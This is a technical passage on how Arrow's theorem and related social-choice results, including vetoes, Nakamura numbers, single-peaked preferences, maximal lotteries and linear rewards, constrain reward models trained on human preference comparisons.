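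Julian Blau and Rajat Deb replaced it in 1977 with milder conditions. The method must treat all pairs of responses by the same rule, and raters moving towards x must never lower x relative to y. Their result also requires at least as many responses as raters. To see why someone must have a veto, suppose that none of ten raters has one. Any nine who agree can then overrule the tenth on any pair. Suppose also that there are ten responses, numbered 1 to 10, and that each rater ranks them in numerical order from a different starting point, returning to 1 after 10. The third rater, for example, ranks 3 first, then 4, and so on up to 10, followed by 1 and 2. Nine raters prefer 1 to 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on, up to the nine who prefer 10 to 1. The collective preferences would then form a cycle, which no ranking can contain, so at least one rater must have a veto.

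With fewer responses than raters, a method can avoid both cycles and vetoes by requiring a large enough majority. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) removes the condition on the numbers of responses and raters, but then establishes only vetoes held by groups. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, instead drop the requirement that all pairs be treated equally. If there are more responses than raters, someone can still veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions, and that minimum depends on how many raters and responses there are.

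### Why scores fall under the strictest case

A reward model can't use any of these looser rankings, because giving each response a single score always produces a complete and transitive ranking. Of any two scores, one is at least as high as the other, and if r(x) ≥ r(y) and r(y) ≥ r(z), then r(x) ≥ r(z). So no scores can make A tie with both B and C while B stays above C.

Developers could try to get round this by treating small gaps as ties. If B scores 1, A scores 0.5 and C scores 0, and a gap has to exceed 0.6 to count, then B ranks above C and A ties with both. A ranking with a fixed margin like this is called a semiorder. Semiorders can express every pattern of agreements and disputes that giving every rater a veto could produce among three responses, but not every pattern among four.

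Suppose the model also offers D, a vague answer that all ten raters place between B and C. The six rank A over B over D over C, and the four rank B over D over C over A. If everyone has a veto, B ranks above D, D ranks above C, and A ties with all three. B's score must then exceed C's by more than two margins, but A's score must be within one margin of both, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any oligarchy of two or more raters when some members hold the first ranking and the rest hold the second, so with four or more responses only a dictatorship is left.

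In *Collective rationality and dictatorship*, Blair and Pollak (1979) showed that Arrow's result holds for semiorders. They had found that one earlier writer asserted this without proof and that another gave an incorrect proof. They also concluded that, in a certain sense, any requirement stronger than transitive strict preference leads to a dictator.

Error bars run into the same difficulty. Suppose developers attach an error bar to every reward and rank x above y only if x's whole bar lies above y's. The model offers a blunt answer and a hedged answer, each in a clear and a muddled version. The six prefer either blunt answer to either hedged one, the four prefer the reverse, and all ten prefer the clear version of each. If everyone has a veto, each clear answer ranks above its muddled counterpart, and every blunt answer ties with every hedged one. But the clear answer whose bar starts higher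 must rank above both muddled answers, including the one it is supposed to tie with.

### Pairwise strengths instead of scores

A model could also give up scores and output a strength for each pair of responses. Sanver and Selçuk (2007), in *Sophisticated Preference Aggregation*, analyse this option for raters whose rankings have no ties. Their method assigns each pair a number ρ(x, y) between 0 and 1, with ρ(x, y) + ρ(y, x) = 1. They impose one consistency condition:

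if ρ(x, y) = 1, then ρ(x, z) ≥ ρ(y, z) for every other response z

In words, if x beats y completely, x must do at least as well as y against anything else. Sanver and Selçuk prove that unanimity and independence still produce an oligarchy, but in a much milder sense. There is a group such that ρ(x, y) is above 0 exactly when at least one member prefers x to y. The group can be the whole pool with equal weights, and ρ(x, y) is then the share of raters who prefer x to y.

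For the fasting raters this gives 0.6 for A against B, 0.6 for A against C, and 1 for B against C. The strengths are consistent, since B and C both get 0.4 against A, but no Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce them. A's score would need to be about 0.41 higher than both B's and C's. B and C would then have equal scores, which predicts a 50–50 split between them, although all ten raters prefer B.

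Every rater still has a limited veto. Anyone who prefers x to y keeps ρ(y, x) below 1, so one dissenter in ten reduces it to 0.9. Duddy and Piggins, who study a closely related model, call this a weak veto, as opposed to a strong veto, which would reduce it to 0. They argue that giving everyone a weak veto need not be undesirable and could even be a requirement of fairness.

The difficulty returns when developers use the strengths to decide what the language model should say. If they count only a strength of 1 as a preference, everyone has a full veto again. If they count anything above one half, they are taking majority votes, which can form a cycle. If they average each response's strengths against all the others, they get its Borda score, so the order of A and B again depends on what raters think of C.

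### How the Bradley-Terry fit avoids a dictator

In the idealised case of one prompt and complete data, the fit respects unanimity and, with a penalty on large scores, gives a full ranking for every profile. It must therefore violate independence. For example, the four dissenters can put A ahead of B just by moving the refusal to last place.

With three or more raters, nobody holds a pairwise veto either. If one rater puts x first and y last, and all the others put y first and x last, y gets the higher score. A single rater can still block a response, as the lone dissenter did with eleven responses, but only when the others' rankings allow it.

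A weaker form of independence lets changed opinions about other responses turn a strict ranking of x and y into a tie, but not reverse it. Cato (2015), in *Weak Independence and Social Semi-Orders*, shows that this condition still gives some rater a veto, even if the collective ranking is only a semiorder, provided there are enough responses. The Bradley-Terry fit violates this condition too, because the four dissenters can reverse the order of A and B, so the result doesn't apply to it.

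Developers could also drop a condition other than independence. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces Arrow's result mainly to a clash between independence and fixity. In his terms, independence means that preferences about unavailable options don't affect the choice, and fixity means that one collective ranking governs the choice whatever is available. A trained reward model has fixity, since A's score stays the same whatever else the language model might have produced. Developers could instead compute new Borda scores for each set of candidates, using fresh judgments from raters or from models of them. A would then beat B by 6–4 if they were the only candidates, but B would win if the refusal were also available. Nobody's view of an absent response would affect the result, but A and B would no longer have a fixed order, so there would be no stable reward to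 train on.

### Do theorems about voting apply to reward models?

Dai and Fleisig find other differences between reward modelling and ordinary elections besides the endless supply of responses and the scattered comparisons described earlier. Raters may not represent the wider population. An election produces one or a few winners, but a reward model has to score any response. Theorists judge voting rules by formal conditions or by how much benefit is lost by choosing the winner, whereas developers judge a reward model by how well it does on prompts and responses outside its training data.

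Arrow's theorem is more relevant to reward models than these differences suggest. Weymark's version allows infinitely many alternatives as long as the number of people is finite, so an unlimited supply of responses does not avoid the theorem. The difference in output brings reward models closer to Arrow's setting, because his theorem is about ranking all the alternatives rather than picking a winner.

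Having each rater compare only some of the pairs doesn't avoid the problem either. For any given assignment of raters to pairs, a method that uses only those judgments still turns each profile into a ranking, so it must violate one of the conditions or have a dictator. It may even violate more of them than a method with full data. For example, if nobody compares B with C, the fit is based only on A beating each of them by 6–4, so it gives B and C the same score even though all ten raters prefer B to C.

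The difference in how people judge success is more substantial. Dai and Fleisig divide the task into combining preferences and generalising them to new responses, and say research has focused almost entirely on generalising. Arrow's theorem covers only combining preferences, so developers can't use it to determine whether a model predicts judgments of new responses well.

To carry the voting conditions over, Dai and Fleisig describe each prompt and response together as a list of numerical features, a. Each rater i, drawn from a larger population, has a list of weights θᵢ for those features and values the response at ⟨θᵢ, a⟩, the weighted sum. Their version of unanimity requires that if every rater in the population values a above a′ by more than some margin ε, the reward model f must do so too:

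f(a) − f(a′) > ε

This applies even to responses that nobody has read.

Their version of the Condorcet condition replaces the majority with an average. The model must score a above a′ by more than ε if the mean of ⟨θᵢ, a − a′⟩ over the population exceeds ε. This could give a small minority great power. Suppose nine raters value A above B by 1 and the tenth values B above A by 10. The mean is then 0.1 in B's favour, so one rater prevails over nine, which a majority condition would never allow. Arrow's framework also leaves out strength of preference and uses only the order in which each person ranks the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow saw no meaningful way to weigh one person's strength of feeling against another's. A reward model trained on comparisons alone doesn't observe those strengths directly.

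Dai and Fleisig call it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that the public can't have direct input, because the conditions worth insisting on depend on the decision. For reward models, it may well be right to give up full independence, which requires that the order of A and B be unaffected by refusals, near-copies and anything else in the comparison set. But the theorem limits how far developers can repair the consequences. Majority votes on each pair achieve independence for the training labels, but the labels can form a cycle, and the fit can turn a cycle into scores only by letting other pairs influence the order of A and B. Reweighting near-copies, as Procaccia and colleagues do, reduces this influence without removing it. To remove it for every possible profile of preferences while respecting unanimity, developers would have to let a single rater decide. They can avoid that only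 if they have reason to think that some profiles will never occur.

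## Does it matter how many raters and responses there are?

Both numbers matter, but the number of responses matters more in practice. Arrow's conditions force a dictator however many raters there are, as long as the number is finite, and an infinite pool removes the dictator only in a sense that no developer can use. The more responses there are, the larger a majority must be before developers can promise always to follow it, and if the number of responses has no limit, the majority must be unanimous.

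### Why a finite pool ends in one rater

If a method meets Arrow's conditions, its decisive groups have four properties, which Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, trace to papers from the 1970s:

- The empty group isn't decisive.
- Adding raters to a decisive group leaves it decisive.
- The raters who belong to both of two decisive groups are decisive by themselves.
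- However the pool splits into two sides, one side is decisive.

Mathematicians call a collection of groups with these properties an ultrafilter. Two opposing sides can't both be decisive, because they have no members in common and the empty group isn't decisive.

These properties shorten the earlier proof that a finite pool has a dictator. Divide any decisive group into two parts, M₁ and M₂. If M₁ isn't decisive, then everyone outside M₁ is, and so are the raters who belong to both that group and the original one, which is exactly M₂. One part is therefore decisive. Halving the group repeatedly and keeping the decisive part shrinks ten raters to five, then at most three, then at most two, then one, who is a dictator. A pool of a million takes at most 20 steps.

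If only strict preference has to be transitive, as in Gibbard's theorem, the decisive groups keep the other three properties, but a split may leave neither side decisive. The halving can then stop at an oligarchy before it reaches a single rater.

### What an infinite pool changes

With infinitely many raters, the halving doesn't have to reach a single person. If the raters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a group can be defined as decisive when it leaves out only finitely many of them. The overlap of two decisive groups is then also decisive, but no single rater is. Neither the even-numbered raters nor the odd-numbered ones are decisive, so a dispute between them ends in a tie. Such ties are acceptable if only strict preference has to be transitive. No single rater holds a veto under this rule, although any infinite group can force a tie.

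A full ranking also requires someone to declare either the evens or the odds decisive, then choose again within that group, and make these choices consistently for every possible split. The axiom of choice, an assumption of set theory that lets mathematicians make infinitely many selections without a rule, guarantees that a consistent set of choices exists. The result is a free ultrafilter, in which no single rater is decisive, and it gives a method that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Bossert and Suzumura note that nobody can define a free ultrafilter explicitly, because the proofs show that one exists without constructing it.

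Peter Fishburn pointed out this escape in 1970. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, showed how little it achieves when the pool is a continuum, in which each rater is a negligible share of the whole. If we divide such a pool into a thousand groups of 0.1% each, the halving argument shows that one group is decisive, so its members prevail even if the other 99.9% all disagree with them. The same is true of a million groups of 0.0001%. No rater is a dictator, but decisive groups can be arbitrarily small. Torres (2002), in *Smallness of Invisible Dictators*, describes an "invisible dictator" as a limit of ever smaller decisive groups.

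In *Social choice with infinite populations*, Chichilnisky and Heal (1997) reached a similar result without assuming independence, requiring instead that the collective preference change continuously with the raters' preferences. The rule they construct adopts the limit of the preferences of raters 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses a free ultrafilter to choose an outcome when there is no limit. No rater is a dictator, because changing one rater's preference doesn't change the limit. But in a finite pool the same rule would copy the last rater, and in an infinite pool an arbitrarily small group still determines the outcome. The outcome can also depend on the order in which the raters are listed.

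Theorists often treat a large pool of raters as a continuum because shares of a population are easier to handle than head counts. This is harmless for results like the Borda theorem, which depend only on shares, but a method that uses only shares can't avoid Arrow's theorem by having infinitely many raters. Suppose half of a continuum prefers A to B and the other half prefers B to A. Under a free ultrafilter, one half is decisive, so the result reverses if the halves exchange rankings, even though the split is still 50–50. A method that uses only shares would give the same result both times, so it must violate one of Arrow's conditions however many raters there are.

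*Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis, 2026) cites two proofs by H. Reiju Mihara that place more general limits on using an infinite pool of raters to avoid a dictator. One shows that, if the range of possible preferences is rich enough, no method for an infinite pool can satisfy unanimity and independence and also treat all raters alike. The other shows that, for a countably infinite pool, any method that meets Arrow's conditions has a dictator if a computer could work out how it ranks each pair. An analysis that finds no dictator in a continuum of raters therefore gives developers no method to implement, and it doesn't show that a dictator's power fades as a real pool grows.

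### The same divide in classification

Fioravanti and colleagues also study raters who sort items into categories instead of ranking them. Suppose raters label responses "safe", "needs a warning" or "harmful", and each rater uses every label at least once. François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin proved in 2016 that, with three or more categories, one rater must be a dictator if the method gives each item one collective label, uses every label, respects unanimity and labels each item based only on the raters' labels for that item. Fioravanti and colleagues show that this theorem holds only for finite pools. In an infinite pool, a free ultrafilter again provides a method without a dictator, but nobody can write it down.

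The situation improves if an item may carry several labels. Fioravanti and colleagues require each label in the collective result to have a supporter whose own classification is enough to secure it. If each item is still decided separately and no item gets a label that nobody proposed, then each label on each item has a fixed group of raters, any one of whom can attach it. This is the reverse of a veto, because members of the group can add the label but can't block it when another member proposes it. A rule that treats all raters alike must then attach every label that anyone proposes.

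For infinite pools, they also find a method that needs no free ultrafilter and gives no rater this power. It attaches a label whenever infinitely many raters propose it. This rule is easy to state, but it gives no guidance for a finite pool, where it would never attach a label.

### How many responses can a supermajority handle?

Real pools are finite, so developers might instead try to avoid both dictators and cycles by requiring a large majority. Suppose x ranks above y only if at least q of the n raters prefer it, and that the two otherwise tie. Any group of q or more raters is then a winning group. The Nakamura number, after Kenjiro Nakamura, is the smallest number of winning groups that have no rater common to all of them. For rules of this kind, Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, give the formula

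Nakamura number = ⌈ n / (n − q) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The reason is that each winning group can leave out at most n − q raters. If k groups are to have no common member, each of the n raters must be missing from at least one of them, so k · (n − q) must be at least n.

By Nakamura's theorem, a rule avoids cycles for every possible set of rater preferences exactly when there are fewer responses than the rule's Nakamura number. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) extends the theorem to infinite pools of raters. For ten raters, the theorem gives the following limits.

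| Raters who must agree (q) | Nakamura number | Responses with no risk of a cycle | Raters needed to stop x ranking above y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | infinite | any number | 1 |

The row for q = 8 shows how the theorem works. A cycle among four responses has four steps, and at most two raters can oppose each step, for at most eight objections in total. But each of the ten raters must oppose at least one step, because no rater's own ranking contains a cycle. That would take at least ten objections, so a cycle is impossible.

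With five responses, ten objections are allowed, and a cycle can occur. One occurs if the raters rank the responses in rotation, as in the example for Blau and Deb's theorem, with two raters for each of the five starting points. Eight of the ten raters then prefer each response to the next, and eight prefer 5 to 1. *Computability of simple games* (2007) uses a similar construction for any collection of winning groups with no common member.

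Adding raters doesn't help if the required share stays the same. A 90% rule is safe for nine responses whether there are ten raters or ten thousand. Weighting the raters can help slightly. Freixas and Kurz describe a rule for sixteen participants, with a total weight of 100 and a quota of 90, that has a Nakamura number of 11 instead of 10. They also show that the Nakamura number can't exceed the number of raters unless some rater is in every winning group and therefore has a veto. When q = 10, all ten raters have one.

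### What this means for a reward model

A supermajority rule doesn't produce scores by itself. In the fasting example, requiring eight raters puts B above C and ties A with both, which no set of scores can reproduce. But when the strict verdicts contain no cycle, developers can always find scores that respect them, provided that tied responses can receive different scores. The Nakamura number therefore limits developers' ability to guarantee that x will score higher than y whenever at least q raters prefer x.

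In the idealised case of complete data on m responses, the Bradley-Terry fit already meets this guarantee as far as any method can. A rater who prefers x to y ranks x at least one place higher, while a rater who disagrees ranks y at most m − 1 places higher. So x has the higher Borda score whenever its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than m − 1 to one, that is, whenever the opponents make up less than 1/m of the pool. Nakamura's condition, that m be smaller than n/(n − q), is equivalent to requiring that the n − q possible opponents make up less than 1/m of the pool.

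The 1/m threshold for blocking the majority's favourite thus reflects more than the choice of loss function. Fitting to majority votes protects a majority's favourite better, but it can't provide a stronger guarantee for every pair. In the five-response cycle, any set of scores must tie or reverse at least one pair that eight of the ten raters rank the same way.

A language model can produce far more responses than there are raters to judge them. Suppose one response ranks above another whenever at least q of the n raters prefer it. If q is below n, some combination of rankings over enough responses produces a cycle. If q equals n, every rater has a veto. Developers can therefore promise to follow every majority of a given size only for a limited set of responses. If raters rank nine responses to a prompt, as some did for InstructGPT, the promise covers majorities above eight ninths, but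 it doesn't extend to other responses the language model may give once training starts.

Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, report that with an infinite pool of raters, a free ultrafilter can rank any number of alternatives without giving anyone a veto, but that no program can decide which groups are winning under it. If a program can decide this and no rater holds a veto, the Nakamura number is finite even for an infinite pool, so this limit remains.

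In a trained model, though, the number of possible texts may overstate the number of responses that matter. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, object that most analyses fix a set of responses in advance, whereas a reward model first turns each response into a list of numerical features. Two responses with the same features get the same score, so a cycle that depends on the difference between them no longer appears. However, the model also can't reproduce any preference between the two.

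A reward model's excess loss can be divided into a part due to treating different responses as the same and a part due to splits in preference that no scores can fit. As the features become finer, the first part shrinks, while a lower bound on the second grows. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail. Coarser features keep the reward model from representing a dispute between raters, but they don't settle it.

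### How likely are cycles?

Nakamura's theorem determines whether any profile could produce a cycle, however unlikely that profile may be. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, instead calculate how often majority votes produce one. They first prove that, when no vote is tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Then they show that, for three or more raters and m responses,

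P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ · m)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The simplest version assumes what theorists call impartial culture, under which each rater independently draws a ranking and all rankings are equally likely.

A rough calculation shows why the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these (about 5.6%) produce a cycle. If we split a longer list of responses into separate sets of three, the sets are independent under impartial culture. With 30 responses, the probability that at least one of the ten sets contains a cycle is 44%, and with 150 responses it is 94%. The true chances are higher because cycles can also involve responses from different sets.

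In this theorem, the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a result about a growing pool of raters. With three responses and a pool so large that only the share of raters holding each ranking matters, Liu and colleagues find a cycle in about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings.

Adding raters can even make cycles rarer. The more general version of the theorem replaces impartial culture with the Luce model, which gives each response a weight. Each rater ranks the responses by randomly drawing one at a time from those left, with chances proportional to weight. If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of the population prefer it. Most of a random sample of three raters will still prefer the lighter one 26% of the time, but with 101 raters this happens less than 0.1% of the time. When all the weights differ, majorities in the whole population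 follow the weights and never form a cycle, so any cycles in the sample arise because it is small.

This weakens Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a reward model will almost certainly fail to represent human preferences. A cycle is a real conflict if the raters are a panel whose own judgments have authority, but if they are a sample from a wider public, a cycle under the Luce model may be noise, and a reward model that smooths it out may represent the public better than the raters' votes do. The theorem also requires all the weights to stay between two fixed limits, so no response can become vastly better or worse than the rest, however many there are. And it counts a single cycle as failure, even though 100 responses contain 161,700 sets of three and the cycle may involve only responses that nobody would put first.

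The absence of a Condorcet winner is more relevant to blocking power, because every response then has at least one other response that it doesn't beat in a majority vote. Liu and colleagues find that this also becomes almost certain as the number of responses, m, grows, but more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance that a winner exists shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for three raters and to 1/m for any even number of raters. It still goes to zero if a minority of the raters have arbitrary rankings, provided the others follow the Luce model.

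Liu and colleagues call impartial culture a strong and often unrealistic assumption. The Luce model relaxes it, but still treats all raters as random draws around one shared set of weights, with no lasting camps. The fasting raters instead form two camps, each with one fixed ranking. The larger camp wins every vote on which the two disagree, so no cycle can form, however many responses the pool ranks.

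## What changes if preferences and rewards follow a restricted pattern?

None of the ten fasting raters ranks the hedged answer, B, last. If developers know that rankings will always follow a pattern like this, majority voting can meet all of Arrow's other conditions without giving anyone a veto. Few other patterns make this possible. Restricting the reward model instead of the raters can make the result worse, because a model that scores responses by a limited set of features may give the highest reward to one response even when every rater prefers the same alternative.

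### Preferences that fit on a line

Suppose the three responses lie on a line from blunt to cautious, in the order A, B, C. A rater's preferences are single-peaked on this line if, on either side of the rater's favourite, the rater prefers whichever of two responses is nearer to it. The six raters' favourite is A. The four raters' favourite is B, and they may rank A and C in either order because those responses lie on opposite sides of B. Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, describe the pattern as a condition on three responses at a time, that the middle one is never ranked last. A rater who ranked B, the hedged answer, last would violate this condition.

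The pattern rules out most rankings when there are four or more responses. Each rater must put a response from one end of the line in last place, a response from either end of the remaining line in next-to-last place, and so on. That leaves 2^(m−1) rankings of m responses, which is 4 of the 6 rankings of three responses but only 512 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting always yields a ranking if preferences are single-peaked and the number of raters is odd. A cycle would need majorities for x over y, y over z and z over x. Any two majorities share a rater, so one rater would rank x over y over z, another y over z over x, and another z over x over y. Each response would then come last for some rater, but with single-peaked preferences the middle response can't come last for anyone. Majority voting also satisfies independence and unanimity, and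 no rater holds a veto because the others can outvote any one rater. The top-ranked response is the favourite of the median rater, the one in the middle when raters are ordered by their peaks.

With an even number of raters, ties can make the result fail. If the fasting raters split five and five, A would tie with both B and C while B beat C 10–0, and no set of scores can reproduce that. An eleventh rater would break the ties.

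Single-peakedness doesn't change the usual Bradley-Terry fit. The six-and-four profile is already single-peaked, and the four still block A because the fit ranks by Borda scores. Developers benefit from single-peakedness only if they take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, and only for prompts whose responses lie on a line.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for the pattern in a related problem, where the "voters" are metrics such as accuracy and running time, and each metric ranks a set of language models. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on an exam benchmark with 57 subjects. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. But when they searched for cycles among accuracy and efficiency metrics, they found some in 51 of the 57 subjects. Each combination had only three to six metrics, and a large pool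 of people is more likely to include someone who breaks the pattern.

### Phantom raters can bring a veto back

Other methods besides majority voting also work on a line. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) describes a family of them based on work by Hervé Moulin. The developers add n − 1 "phantom" raters with rankings fixed in advance to the n real raters, then take majority votes among all 2n − 1. The total is odd, so there are no ties to spoil the ranking. Real raters outnumber phantoms, so unanimity holds, and the method treats all real raters alike.

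The positions of the phantoms determine who can block a response. Suppose the developers add nine phantoms to the ten fasting raters. Some phantoms always prefer the more cautious of two responses, and the rest always prefer the blunter one. A response then needs 10 of the 19 votes to beat another.

| Cautious phantoms | Blunt phantoms | Raters needed to rank the more cautious response higher | Winner, six and four | Winner, nine and one |
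|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | A | A |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | A | A |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | B | A |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | B | B |

In the last row, a single rater who prefers the more cautious of two responses always prevails, even against the other nine. This is stronger than a pairwise veto because it also rules out a tie. A rater who prefers the blunter response can't block anything, so the raters' powers don't conflict the way vetoes on opposite sides of a dispute would.

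If all the phantoms are cautious, the winner is whichever rater's favourite lies nearest the cautious end. Bhattacharya and Pramanik call this an extreme rule. One rater whose favourite is the refusal can impose it on everyone else. The rule is anonymous, meaning that it ignores who holds which ranking, so every rater has the same veto. Bhattacharya and Pramanik also prove that if preferences are single-peaked, raters can never gain by misreporting them under extreme rules, which isn't guaranteed with the Bradley-Terry fit.

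### Why a second dimension restores the dictator

Responses usually differ in more than one way. Suppose they vary in both bluntness and length, so that each response is a point in a plane. Suppose also that each rater has an ideal point and prefers whichever response is closer to it. This restriction doesn't help, though it still looks strong.

For any three responses that form a triangle, one point of the plane is equally far from all three, and raters whose ideal points lie at or around it can rank the responses in all 13 possible ways, including ties. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to those three responses, so some rater is a dictator over them. Two triangles that share a side have the same dictator, because different dictators could disagree about the shared pair. As long as the responses don't all lie on one line, a chain of triangles connects every pair to every other pair, so one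 rater dictates the whole ranking.

Le Breton and Weymark call this style of proof the local approach and trace it to a 1979 paper by Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite. Their survey covers public goods, private goods that people value selfishly, and lotteries. They conclude that some version of Arrow's theorem typically still holds for methods that must produce a full ranking, except when preferences are single-peaked in one dimension. So developers can't assume they avoid the theorem just because raters' preferences have a sensible structure.

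### Choosing a lottery instead of a response

A language model doesn't have to give the same response every time, so developers could aim for a lottery, which assigns a probability to each response. Whether this avoids Arrow's theorem depends on how raters compare lotteries. Under expected utility theory, each rater gives every response a value and ranks lotteries by their average value. A rater can then rank three lotteries that form a triangle in any order, so the same argument produces a dictator.

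In 2020, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt avoided this problem by changing how raters are assumed to compare lotteries over responses. In their model, a rater prefers one lottery to another if a response drawn from the first is more likely to rank above a response drawn from the second than below it, by that rater's own ranking. Raters may still rank individual responses in any order. Brandl and Brandt proved that exactly one anonymous method then satisfies independence and unanimity. It compares two lotteries by drawing a response from each and averaging the raters' verdicts. The resulting collective preferences can form cycles, but there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats.

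An unbeaten lottery of this kind is known as a maximal lottery. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, the margin of y over y′ is M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y), and a lottery p is maximal if

Σ p(y) · M(y, y′) ≥ 0 for every response y′, summing over all y

In the fasting example, A has a margin of 0.2 over each of the others, so the maximal lottery always picks A and the four can't block it. Suppose instead that four raters rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and three rank C over A over B. The majorities form a cycle, with margins of 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. The maximal lottery then picks A with probability 40%, B with 20% and C with 40%, and no response has a positive expected margin against it.

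A group can guarantee that a response gets zero probability only if it contains at least half the raters. If more than half of all raters rank A last, A loses to every other response and gets zero probability. The lottery always chooses A if more than half rank it first, regardless of how many responses there are.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses raters prefer, without giving either a score of its own. They then look for a policy π, meaning a rule for giving responses, whose worst win rate against any rival policy is as high as possible:

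maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

In practice, the language model learns by playing against versions of itself. For a single prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model, the solution to this game is a maximal lottery.

Halpern and colleagues also report bounds on how much average satisfaction each method can lose. They assume that each rater assigns every response a private value between 0 and 1, and that a number η measures how reliably choices follow those values. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. For large η, any method given only one comparison per rater has a distortion of at least about η/2. Nash learning achieves that bound, whereas Bradley-Terry rewards without a drift penalty have a distortion of at least about η, and possibly as much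 as a multiple of η². However, near-copies of a response can affect maximal lotteries, no matter how close the copies are, even though exact copies don't. Developers who use maximal lotteries also lose the single reward that they could inspect or reuse.

### When the reward is a weighted sum of features

In real reward models, as noted earlier, all scores depend on the same parameters. The simplest case is a linear reward, a weighted sum of each response's numerical features φ(y):

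r(y) = ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y)

Developers get a linear model like this if they remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use the outputs of the remaining layers as fixed features and train only the weights θ. Many developers also train the features, so the linear model is a simplification.

Restricting the reward to a single feature can change which raters are able to block which responses. Suppose the reward depends only on bluntness, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. A positive weight puts A first, a negative weight puts C first, and no weight puts B alone at the top. Fitting the six-and-four data gives a weight of about 0.58, so A wins. All the raters prefer B to C, the refusal. This lifted B above A when scores were free, but here it raises the weight on bluntness and so helps A. If a share s of the raters rank B over C over A and the rest rank A over B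 over C, the weight stays positive as long as s is below two thirds, so even a 60% majority that ranks A last would fail to block it.

In that example the collective ranking still respects unanimity, because B scores above C. But Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that linear rewards can violate unanimity too. Their theorem covers Bradley-Terry and many other losses. The loss must be able to fall below its value at a tie, and it must be either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the preferred response falls further behind. For any such loss, there are features and raters for which every rater prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks them the other way round. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof uses a wrong value of θ but say that it can be corrected.

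Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with one rater, three responses and a requirement that θ have length 1. The features are (1, 0) for x, (0, 0) for y and (−δ, δ) for z, where δ is very small. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the rater's own weights are 0.5 and 1. The rater then values x at 0.5, z at 0.005 and y at 0, and so prefers x to z to y. The loss is

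log(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + log(1 + e^(−(1.01θ₁ − 0.01θ₂))) + log(1 + e^(−0.01(θ₂ − θ₁)))

The terms stand for x over y, x over z, and z over y. The last term stays close to 0.69 whatever the weights are, because y and z have nearly the same features. The other two shrink as θ₁ grows. The best weights are therefore about (1, 0.004), which score z slightly below y even though the only rater prefers z to y.

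Hollender and Kraiczy compare the length limit to a budget. Comparisons between very different responses, or in directions that occur often in the data, have the most influence on how the fit allocates it. Disagreement among raters can also impose a limit without an explicit rule, because if some prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, the loss penalises a large reward gap in either direction.

Their proof also gives an example with three raters and no length limit. The version below reverses the signs of the features so that the misranked pair ranks at the top. Two raters care only about the first feature and rank E over F over G over H. The third cares only about the second feature and ranks H over G over E over F.

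| Response | First feature | Second feature | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| G | −1.52 | 2.04 | −0.53 |
| H | −1.88 | 2.75 | −0.87 |

All three raters prefer E to F, yet F gets the highest reward, so even the whole pool acting together fails to block it. The raters split 2–1 on the other five comparisons, and the loss is smallest when E and F score about 0.5 above G and about 0.9 above H. Only weights close to −0.95 on both features produce those gaps, and negative weights favour F because it has slightly less than E of everything the raters value. If the scores had not been tied to the features, the Bradley-Terry fit would have put E first.

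This example matters even if unanimity is rare in a large pool, because unanimous agreement is the strongest support that raters can give to E over F. If it isn't enough here, a 99% majority wouldn't be enough either. Hollender and Kraiczy also recommend thinking of the "raters" as a few written principles by which a developer judges responses, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than as a large pool.

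### More flexible rewards

A more flexible reward model can satisfy more comparisons at once, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that no fixed amount of flexibility is always enough. For rewards that are polynomials of degree d in the features, they construct a failure with d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They position the responses so that only one polynomial of that degree gives the best scores for the disputed comparisons, and that polynomial contradicts every rater's ranking of the remaining pair.

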